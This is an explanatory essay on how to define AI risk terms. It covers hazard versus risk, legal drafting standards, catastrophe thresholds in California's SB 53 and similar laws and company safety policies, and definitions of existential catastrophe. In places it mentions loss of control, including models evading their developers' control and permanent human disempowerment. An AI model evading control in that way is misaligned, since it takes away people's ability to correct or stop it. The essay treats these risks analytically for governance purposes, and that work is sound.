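# How to define AI risk concepts such as catastrophic harm and loss of control

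## What does a definition of an AI risk have to do?

Governments, AI companies and researchers use a small set of terms for what could go badly wrong with artificial intelligence. Two of them are "catastrophic harm", which is harm above some level of severity, and "loss of control", which broadly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The terms are used most often about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A legislature can use such a term to define legal duties, a company can use it to set a threshold beyond which it promises to hold back a model, and a forecaster can estimate the probability of the event it describes.

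People who use these terms often mean different things by them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". A broad definition of loss of control includes a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails, while older work in the field reserved the idea for crossing a threshold that puts humanity's existence at risk. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that diverging definitions make it harder to build working safety frameworks and choose suitable interventions.

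### Harm, hazard and risk

The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* uses the example of water spilled on the floor of a room to distinguish "hazard" from "risk", which people often confuse. The water is a hazard because someone could slip on it. If the staff put a barrier across the doorway, the hazard remains but the risk becomes very small. If someone slipped and broke a wrist, that injury would be the harm.

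*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, makes the same distinction more formally. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the spill, exposure is the number of people who walk through, and this is the only part the barrier changes. The hazardous event is a slip, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm depends on whether there is a handrail within reach.

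Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies this scheme to AI and treats a model's capability as the hazard. In his biological weapons case, the hazard is a model with the relevant biological knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. He places the knowledge at the "potential" end of the chain because it is also useful for medical research, though he grants that picking out one source as the hazard is partly subjective. A company that measures what its model can do has therefore measured a hazard but doesn't yet know the risk, which also depends on who gets access to the model and what safeguards are in place.

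Official sources use "hazard" less consistently. The risk lexicon of OPSS, the British product safety regulator, adopts the "potential source" wording but also quotes European guidelines that make a hazard an "intrinsic property" of a product. In French, *risque* can mean the hazard as well as the risk, as Electropedia's *risk* (2013) notes. *Name it to tame it*, a post from the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), calls an event in which an AI system is potentially harmful an "AI hazard", which covers the near miss as well as the puddle. For AI, the most useful sense is the broadest, in which a hazard is any state or source that can lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. This includes dangerous capabilities and badly configured test environments.

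### Three ways to define a poison

There are at least three ways to say what a poison is, and each has a counterpart in the debate over AI.

An outcome definition identifies a thing by its consequences. For example, it might define a poison as a substance that has killed or sickened somebody. That is easy to apply once there is a victim, but useless before then. *Hazard vs. risk*, a public explainer from the European Food Safety Authority, counts a poisonous mushroom as a hazard even while it is still growing in the woods. A purely backward-looking outcome definition would exclude the mushroom until it had harmed someone. The definition could instead cover any "substance likely to kill", but then whoever applies it has to make a forecast.

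A property definition identifies a thing by features it has regardless of what happens later. For example, a toxicologist might call a substance a poison if a stated dose per kilogram of body weight kills half the rats in a trial. An inspector can apply this definition to a mushroom before anyone eats it. But someone has to choose the dose and trust that results in rats apply to people.

A functional-role definition identifies a thing by what it does in a system, a causal chain or a procedure. The poison in a bait, for example, is whatever ingredient kills the animal. By this definition, the same molecule, warfarin, is a poison in rat bait and a medicine when given to a heart patient.

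The distinction between outcomes and properties is less clear than the labels suggest, since toxicity is a property but researchers establish it by counting how many rats a substance kills. The useful difference is that a property definition lets us classify a mushroom as toxic before anyone eats it. Similarly, testers observe what an AI model does in a controlled setting so that they can describe its capabilities before its release.

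In AI policy, outcome definitions are based on deaths or dollars, while property definitions are based on what a model can do. Role definitions are rarer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) comes close to one when it describes what anyone needs to be in control of something, such as the ability to set goals and a working control loop.

### The jobs

The best way to define an AI risk depends on what the definition is for. Five uses come up repeatedly in AI governance, and the person applying the definition is in a quite different situation in each.

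| Job | Who applies the definition, and when | What that person needs from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggering a legal duty | A developer, and later a regulator or court; before any harm, if the duty is preventive | A yes or no from facts the developer can get |
| Setting a company's threshold | The company's staff, before they train or release a model | A line they can see coming, with time left to act |
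| Designing a test | Researchers, in a controlled setting | A feature they can bring out and measure |
| Classifying an incident | Investigators or database editors, afterwards | Criteria that work on incomplete facts |
| Resolving a forecast | Whoever judges the question, on a fixed date | An answer from public evidence that both sides would accept |

Mistakes in a definition harm outsiders most directly when the definition is used in law, where even very basic terms cause trouble. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system's developers rather than to the underlying model because it found that components added around the model had elicited the output. The boundary between "model" and "system"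 therefore bore on who was criminally liable.

Classifying incidents requires a different kind of definition. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) starts by distinguishing actual from potential harm. It defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms, among them injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of human rights. Somebody sorting news reports can use this definition, but it can't trigger a precaution because it applies only after the harm has happened. The OECD has a separate category for harm that hasn't happened yet. A "serious AI hazard" is something that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or disaster, in the wording reproduced by techUK, a British technology trade association.

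A definition can work well for one purpose and badly for another. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) suggests that lawmakers worried about machines that injure people might regulate systems capable of physical interaction, which he defines as using sensors to perceive the physical environment and effectors to manipulate it. This definition is close to ideal for someone designing a test, because a few hours in a workshop will usually show whether a machine meets it. It is too broad for a law, because it covers vending machines as well as industrial robots. Schuett raises this objection himself and proposes combining elements, so that a law might cover facial recognition (an application) for law enforcement when developers build it with supervised learning (a technique).

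### What lawyers ask of a definition

Schuett also lists six requirements for legal definitions, which he derives from European and American law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's purpose. It also must not be under-inclusive, or the law will miss cases it exists to deal with. It must be precise, so that people can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should also be practicable, meaning that people can apply it with little effort using information they typically have, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

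The requirements differ in legal force. Schuett traces the ban on over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality. He traces precision and understandability to the principle of legal certainty in Europe and the vagueness doctrine in the United States. A regulation that violates these higher-ranking principles can be void, whereas practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice. He warns that the list is probably incomplete and that other jurisdictions may weigh the requirements differently.

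Definitions of "artificial intelligence" meet these requirements poorly. Schuett finds them over-inclusive, because they cover harmless game-playing programs, and some are under-inclusive too. A definition that requires AI to be able to achieve its goals excludes a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, which is the car one would most want to regulate. Schuett admits that his verdicts are subjective, but Weitzel (2025), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar view from a much larger sample. Weitzel reviewed one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would count a sundial as AI and another third don't define the term at all.

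Schuett answers the objection that courts already cope with many vague words in laws. He argues that "AI" is an especially vague term, and that leaving it to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. He advises lawmakers to stop using "AI" to set a law's scope and to start from the specific risks they want to reduce. That seems right, but much then depends on how those risks are defined. If a statute applies wherever there is a danger of catastrophe or loss of control, those terms have to meet the same six requirements, and it is far from obvious that they do better than "AI" did.

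### What Carnap asked of a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on the more general problem of how to replace a vague concept with an exact one, a procedure he called explication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, one first clarifies the vague concept with examples and informal explanation, enough to show which use of the word is meant and for what purpose. Then one proposes a replacement and judges it by four criteria.

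- **Similarity.** The new concept should preserve many of the intended uses of the old one. It need not preserve them all. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although in ordinary speech whales had been fish.
- **Exactness.** The new concept should have clear rules of use, if possible inside a clear and exact language. Science has often moved from a yes-or-no concept ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") to a quantity (a temperature of 25 degrees).
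- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept should be useful in theory, for example in stating general laws.
- **Simplicity.** This comes last, and only matters between candidates that do equally well on the rest.

When Carnap applied this procedure to "confirmation", he found that the word covered two concepts, each of which needed its own definition. "Evidence E confirms hypothesis H" could mean that P(H | E), the probability of H given the evidence, is above some fixed threshold, so that H is now likely to be true. Or it could mean that P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence, so that the evidence has added some support. If the threshold is 90%, a finding that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. Confusing the two senses had helped produce the absurd result that every statement seemed to confirm every other.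 A term that covers everything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction may well need more than one definition too.

Carnap held that no replacement for a concept is the "correct" one and that several can coexist for different purposes, such as the jobs in the table above. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that a new concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that the original problem often came from loose wording and disappears once the wording improves. That is a decent answer in science but a less reassuring one in law, where people who asked for protection from catastrophe may get protection from whatever the drafters found easy to specify. Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which serves theory, from making a term more exact for purely practical reasons. Most statutory definitions are of the practical kind. They don't need to yield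 general laws, but they do have to be practicable, a condition Carnap never set.

### Exact and wrong

Exactness and similarity are separate items on Carnap's list because a definition can have one without the other. The legal scholar Colin Diver worked through an example in 1983. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, took the American rule that then barred anyone who had reached a sixtieth birthday from piloting commercial flights. He supposed that the regulator's real aim was for pilots to stop when the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of finding and training a replacement. He then compared three ways of writing the rule:

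1. No one may fly after turning sixty.
2. No one may fly who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident.
3. No one may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables.

Everyone knows what a sixtieth birthday is, so the first rule is what Diver calls transparent. But it lacks congruence, his term for the fit between a rule and its purpose, because it would ground many pilots who ought to keep flying and might let some fly who shouldn't. "Unreasonable risk" looks much closer to the purpose, but people will interpret it in widely different ways. The tables may be both objective and accurate, but they are hard to use, so they score badly on what he calls accessibility.

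Diver sketches a way to measure transparency and congruence separately. A sample of people apply the rule to hypothetical cases. Transparency is how far their answers agree with each other, and congruence is how far they agree with the answers the rulemaker wanted. Under the birthday rule, for example, every respondent would ground a perfectly fit pilot of sixty-one whom the rulemaker would want to keep, so on this case they all agree with each other but none agrees with the rulemaker. Diver's extreme example is a rule that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot, which is perfectly clear but has nothing to do with flying.

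Amending the rules doesn't solve the problem. If the regulator lets "reasonably healthy" sixty-year-olds continue, the rule becomes vague again. If it exempts those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, the rule is exact but measures the wrong thing. Adding a list of factors (age, alertness, experience) to "unreasonable risk" helps very little unless the rule also defines and weights them, and then it starts to resemble the tables.

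The birthday rule may still be a good one. Diver proposes comparing formulations by their total social costs and benefits, and he notes that a plain rule may win more voluntary compliance. An exact number can be worth having even when it misclassifies people, provided that the misclassifications do less harm than the disputes it prevents. The same applies to a law that defines catastrophe by a number of deaths, which is as clear as an age limit but excludes a disaster that falls one death short.

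## How much harm counts as catastrophic?

Published thresholds for catastrophic harm range from 51 dead or injured people to roughly 820 million deaths, and several AI companies give no number.

The lowest thresholds are in American state law. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" and sets the threshold at more than 50 people (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act now defines the term in the same words, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor signed that version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, and a Senate amendment of 19 May 2026 also uses "more than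 50 people" (Illinois General Assembly, 2026).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of the companies, assessing the safety policies of twelve developers. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording below is from the versions assessed in the paper. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026.

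Scholars of global risk reserve the term for much greater harm. In their 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković drew no sharp line, but they treated 10,000 deaths as too few and 10 million as enough. In some tournaments, forecasters estimate the probability that 10% of humanity will die.

| Who set the threshold | Version | Level of harm |
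| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Amended 27 March 2026 | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Senate amendment of 19 May 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| xAI | August 2025 | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
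| OpenAI | As assessed in 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Meta | As assessed in 2025 | No number; a list of "catastrophic outcomes" for each kind of risk |
| Google DeepMind | As assessed in 2025 | "Severe harm", undefined |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | "Catastrophic harm"; Stelling and colleagues credit it with no figure |
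| Chin | September 2025 | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 2008 | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be enough |
| Forecasting tournaments | | Death of 10% of humanity |

With about 8.2 billion people alive, the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is 820 million people, roughly 16 million times California's threshold of 50. The Second World War, which killed about 3% of the people then living, would fall well short of the tournament's threshold. Two people could therefore agree on everything AI will do in the next ten years and still give very different probabilities of an "AI catastrophe" if one uses California's definition and the other uses the tournament's.

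The thresholds differ partly because the definitions serve different purposes. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a low threshold places little burden on anyone. OpenAI's policy commits the company to halting further development at its highest capability level, and a company would want a more serious reason to do that.

The sums of money are harder to explain. Most of these thresholds give both a number of people and a dollar amount, and dividing the dollars by the people gives an implied exchange rate. The rate is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured in SB 53, $10 million per death for xAI, about $100 million per person for OpenAI, and $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković. Probably nobody intended these rates, but the dollar amounts differ so much that a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of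 property and hurt no one could count as catastrophic in California while falling far below OpenAI's threshold.

### California's definition, clause by clause

SB 53's definition matters most because two other states have adopted very similar ones. Under it, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The definition also has three exclusions.

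"Foreseeable and material" describes the probability of harm, but SB 53 defines neither word. The Act sets the severity threshold as an exact number of people and leaves the probability to somebody's judgement. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill a million people. The expected toll is 100 lives, but the Act doesn't settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is material.

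The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Deployment here means making a model available to a third party, so the other three words cover models that a company keeps to itself. The model must be a frontier model, which the Act defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model below that threshold can't pose a "catastrophic risk" in the defined sense, whatever it is able to do. Yet in the findings at the start of the Act, the legislature warns that models behind the frontier may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk". It must be using the phrase there in its ordinary sense, which is evidently broader than the statutory one.

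A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause, or even its main one. A terrorist who releases a nerve agent is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that helped to make the agent may have contributed materially. One exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. This exclusion seems redundant, because the main clause already requires a material contribution.

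Deaths and serious injuries count equally toward the threshold, which is met at 51 people. The Act doesn't define "serious injury", but it uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury" elsewhere, which gives a lawyer some room to argue that severe psychiatric injury counts here. "Property" includes intangible property. However, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a hearing on 11 September 2025, losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in share prices, don't count, however large.

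The model must also have done one of three things:

1. It gave expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it did was a cyberattack, or would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
3. It evaded the control of its developer or user.

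The second item is awkward to apply because whether a killing is murder depends partly on the killer's state of mind, and the Act doesn't define an equivalent for a model. The other two exclusions cover information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and lawful activity of the federal government.

A few invented cases show how much these clauses affect what counts as catastrophic, compared with the number 50. In each case, the risk was material and the developer could foresee it.

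| Case | Deaths | Does it meet the definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives a terrorist expert help in making a nerve agent | 51 | Yes |
| The same attack with one victim fewer | 50 | No |
| One hundred separate incidents with 40 deaths each | 4,000 | No, because no single incident passes 50 |
| Hackers direct a model at every step as it shuts down a city's hospitals | 200 | Probably not, because people supervised it |
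| A model that hospitals use for prescriptions gets the doses wrong one night | 500 | Probably not, because an honest error isn't on the list |
| A nerve agent again, made from instructions that are also in a library book | 1,000 | Probably not, because the information was public |

The third case is the most troubling because it has 80 times as many deaths as the second, yet neither meets the definition. Still, the single-incident rule has some merit. If deaths were added up across incidents, any product with enough users would eventually pass 50, as every popular model of car does, and the definition would cover popular products as well as dangerous ones. But the rule depends on how incidents are counted, and the Act doesn't define "incident". If one faulty update to a model caused all hundred accidents on the same afternoon, a court might well call that a single incident with 4,000 deaths.

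### From 100 people to 50

An earlier version of the bill dealt with this better. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a definition that required harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have covered a campaign of one hundred linked attacks with 40 deaths each, but not unrelated accidents.

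By the 5 September version, legislators had halved the number to more than 50 and removed "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee's September analysis lists how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as by dropping mandatory audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The list includes the narrowing and refining of various definitions but omits the new number, which by itself broadens the bill.

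Other changes, by contrast, narrowed the definition. The July bill covered a model that would "assist in" a cyberattack, or commit what would be a serious crime with "limited human intervention". The September version required the model to act with no meaningful human oversight in both cases. The July bill also had a separate term, "dangerous capability", for what a model has the capacity to do. This was a property definition, which a tester could have applied before anything went wrong. The September version folded it into "catastrophic risk", where the list now describes what a model does during an incident.

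New York also lowered its number. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, and an amendment later replaced both the term and the figure with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a de facto national standard for compliance. California's figure, which was introduced between two drafts of one bill, has become the usual American one mostly because other states wanted their laws to match.

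It may not matter much whether the figure is 50 or 100. Before an event, nobody can tell a risk of killing 60 people from a risk of killing 120, and most of the scenarios that worry legislators, such as an engineered pathogen, could kill far more than either. The choice matters more afterwards, when officials know how many people died and must decide whether the number meets the threshold. The figure is likely to stay. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the Act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but this review doesn't include the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Inflation will slowly lower the $1 billion threshold in real terms.

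### What the companies commit to

SB 53 leaves each large developer to set its own thresholds for when a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how clearly companies do this. They scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

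The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others were below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm would be unacceptable. xAI's figure of 100 deaths applies only to misuse, and the company has no equivalent for loss of control. Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms. It also declines to set explicit criteria for accepting risk under its thresholds for misaligned models, because it says these are still exploratory.

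Meta got the highest mark for describing its tolerance in words, because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent. One is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through fraud and scams, which is recognisable, though nobody could say exactly when damage becomes widespread. Another is the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which is clearer but describes an event rather than an amount of harm. A break-in at one company might cost a few million dollars, well below any of the numerical thresholds for catastrophe above.

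Readers have reason to discount the scores somewhat. Stelling and colleagues judged what the policies contain, so a careless company with a detailed policy would score higher than a careful one with a terse policy. They acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational and that scoring takes judgement, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third. The findings on risk tolerance don't depend much on any of this, because readers can check that "severe" has no number attached.

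A more serious objection is that a number might be worse than none. There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate frequencies, so a company that promised to keep the annual chance of 1,000 deaths below 1 in 100,000 would have no good way to check whether it was keeping its promise. The assessment answers that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't examine it. Writing the tolerance down also lets people see when the company weakens it. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds that the final version left out, and people noticed only because the draft had included them. I find this convincing as an argument for stating how severe an outcome the company has in mind, but weaker as an argument for stating a probability.

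OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to take competitors into account. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that if a rival built a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself, because its own addition to the risk would be small. SB 53's exclusion for public information similarly depends on what difference the model made. This is a fair way to assign responsibility, but if each company measures only what it adds to the risk its rivals already pose, the total can keep growing without any company crossing a threshold. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards across the industry could slip in this way.

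### Which harms count at all?

Nearly all these thresholds are based on casualties and financial losses. People disagree about whether to include other kinds of harm, although most of the argument has been about the word "safety" rather than "catastrophe".

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) explain why engineers have traditionally limited safety to physical harm to people, property and the environment. Almost everyone agrees that such harm is bad, which makes it a politically neutral basis for regulation. It is usually visible, so investigators can identify and measure it, and it fits what people ordinarily mean by being safe. Limiting safety to physical harm also suited the systems in use when safety engineering took shape, between the 1950s and the 1980s. A typical system did one job in one place and followed fixed rules, so its possible effects on society at large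 were limited.

The usual reply is that AI systems are different, because the same model can be used in courts, hospitals and newsrooms at once and can do damage there without injuring anybody. This is the argument for counting systemic harm, meaning harm to whole communities or institutions, such as racial bias in access to health care or the erosion of democratic norms. Several British bodies have accepted it. The government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) included "future societal harms" among the things relevant to safety, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, asked for an "expansive" definition. The argument is stronger when the question is what counts as catastrophic, because systemic harm can be so severe. Most people would think the loss of a country's democracy a greater disaster than an explosion that injured 51 people.

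Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues agree that physical harm is too narrow, but they argue against adding systemic harm. They say its effects are indirect and slow, depend on political decisions and economic conditions that have little to do with the model, and can't be found by looking at the model's outputs. They also worry about overload, citing the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine that the American agency for workplace safety were also responsible for preventing discrimination and retraining laid-off workers. The first argument concerns what safety engineers can measure with current methods. It is a reason to leave systemic harm out of a definition that triggers a legal duty, because a developer must be able to determine whether the definition is met, but it doesn't show that the harm is small or that nobody should be responsible for it.

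They would add psychological harm instead, which they define as emotional or mental suffering or distress. They cite the regulation of social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological". They also argue that psychologists now have decent tools for assessing such harm. Their definition is deliberately wide enough to include passing frustration, but they point out that a system is unsafe only if the risk it poses is unacceptable, so minor distress need not make it unsafe. That works for a safety assessment, in which somebody weighs the risks, but it wouldn't work for a threshold like California's, which just counts people, because a popular chatbot probably frustrates more than 50 people every minute. Such a threshold would need to set a minimum severity for psychological harm, as "serious injury" does for physical harm.

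*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) examines how the meaning of "safety" has changed. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how harm-related concepts expand over time. They can expand vertically, to include milder cases, or horizontally, to include new kinds. "Bullying" once meant intentional, repeated aggression among children towards somebody weaker. It expanded vertically when people began to apply it to single or unintentional acts, and horizontally when they applied it to adults in offices and to online messages. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" has expanded vertically to include everyday mental wellbeing, and horizontally to include new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice.

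People who complain about "creep" tend to have bias and misinformation in mind. But Fearnley and Habli classify existential risk as horizontal creep too, because it adds concerns about human agency and the long-term future that safety engineers never dealt with. So someone who wants to reserve "AI safety" for preventing human extinction can't appeal to the term's original meaning. A history of expansion also doesn't show that the expansion was a mistake, and Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether it was. On their account, the old meaning reflected what older machines could do. They do think the expansion has had drawbacks, because it has split researchers into factions and makes it easier for a company to present an ordinary improvement in a model as progress on safety. One benefit is that developers who have to argue that a system is safe must now specify which harms they mean.

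The dispute seems easier to resolve if we separate kinds of harm from degrees of harm, because a definition can then add a new kind without lowering the threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates reported incidents under 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), each on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". An incident can be catastrophic for people's mental health while its physical harm is negligible. But MIT notes that because the tracker rates one incident at a time, it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. SB 53 has the same limitation. If California added psychological and systemic harm to its definition but kept the words "single incident", the definition would still exclude most systemic harm.

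## Can catastrophe be defined without counting deaths or dollars?

Two groups of researchers have tried to define catastrophe by a fraction instead of a fixed number of deaths or dollars. Philosophers who study existential risk consider what share of humanity's future an event destroys. A 2026 paper on the mathematics of AI agents measures what share of people's achievements an agent undoes. Under both approaches, the size of a catastrophe depends on what would have happened without it and how much that would have been worth.

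### Losing the future

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) praises this definition for being easy to understand, but gives a hypothetical case that it handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

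Under Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, the catastrophe occurs at the takeover. The definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It specifies "premature" extinction because humanity will eventually die out whatever it does. Toby Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers the two essentially equivalent, since extinction destroys all potential and Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include whatever we evolve into.

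Defining an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss creates a problem when recovery is unlikely but possible. Suppose a regime takes over the world but leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It would be odd to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because we have the same reasons to avoid it as if there were no escape. But if we call it one and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability.

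For example, suppose that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth 0, and humanity has a 90% chance of staying free. The expected value is 90. If the takeover cuts the chance of freedom to 1%, the expected value falls to 1, which is a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. If the last chance of escape then disappears, that is a second catastrophe, because all the remaining expected value is lost. An escape would instead raise the expected value, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

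Greaves reaches a similar definition by asking what "potential" could mean. She concludes that the sensible reading is expected value. If potential meant the best future still possible, an event that left a 1% chance of escape would not reduce it at all. She defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys more than some large share α of the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

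Her other refinement is to distinguish causing a catastrophe from revealing one. If the regime is secretly impossible to overthrow and people find this out years later, they lose hope, but the discovery itself does no damage. Greaves therefore prefers to ask how the future would go if the event happened, holding fixed whatever the event doesn't cause. By that test, the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it.

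One could instead define catastrophe by the value actually lost, without any probabilities. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable option, but it has strange results. Nobody living under the regime could be sure whether the takeover had been an existential catastrophe until they knew whether the regime would last. And helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it unforeseeably led to a permanent dictatorship a century later.

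### Whose idea of potential?

All these definitions rely on a view of what makes a future desirable, and people disagree about that. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists accommodating different values among the main challenges for the study of existential risk. A later version calls Bostrom's definition "techno-utopian" and describes the definitions based on expected value as more abstract but very similar. If humanity lost the ability to settle other planets, someone who would be content with a small, stable human population that never leaves the Earth would see little harm, while someone who hopes for trillions of future people would see the loss of nearly everything.

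The disagreement extends even to extinction. If the value of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss. Greaves points out that the loss is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, since people who are never born aren't there to be harmed. Someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering may not think early extinction is bad, and some writers think extinction would be good because of what humans do to animals.

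Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat "value" as a placeholder for whatever we care about, and say the various definitions usually agree on what counts as an existential risk. That answer is adequate for asteroids, but AI produces harder cases. In one that Greaves mentions, an AI without feelings replaces humanity and then creates large numbers of other beings who live good lives. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe, which would surprise many people.

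Another reply is to drop the evaluation and describe the events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three endpoints:

- **Human extinction.** Every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared.
- **Irreversible civilizational collapse.** People may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization.
- **Permanent human disempowerment.** People have lost "meaningful influence" over where civilization is going, with no realistic way to get it back, though they may be alive and prosperous.

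Extinction is the only endpoint on the list that is purely descriptive. The full definition of collapse mentions humanity's "long-term potential", and someone has to decide which influence is meaningful. The list still helps people see which endpoint they are arguing about, and evidence for one endpoint isn't automatically evidence for another.

Greaves doubts that a descriptive definition has much advantage over one that refers to value. If the definition refers to value, people with different values will agree that an existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events qualify. A descriptive definition lets them agree on which events qualify, but they will still disagree about how bad those events are. She finds neither kind clearly better for discussion. For a law or a forecast, though, a descriptive definition does seem clearly better, because a judge can decide whether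 an event has happened without first settling population ethics.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known probability estimates for this kind of catastrophe come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

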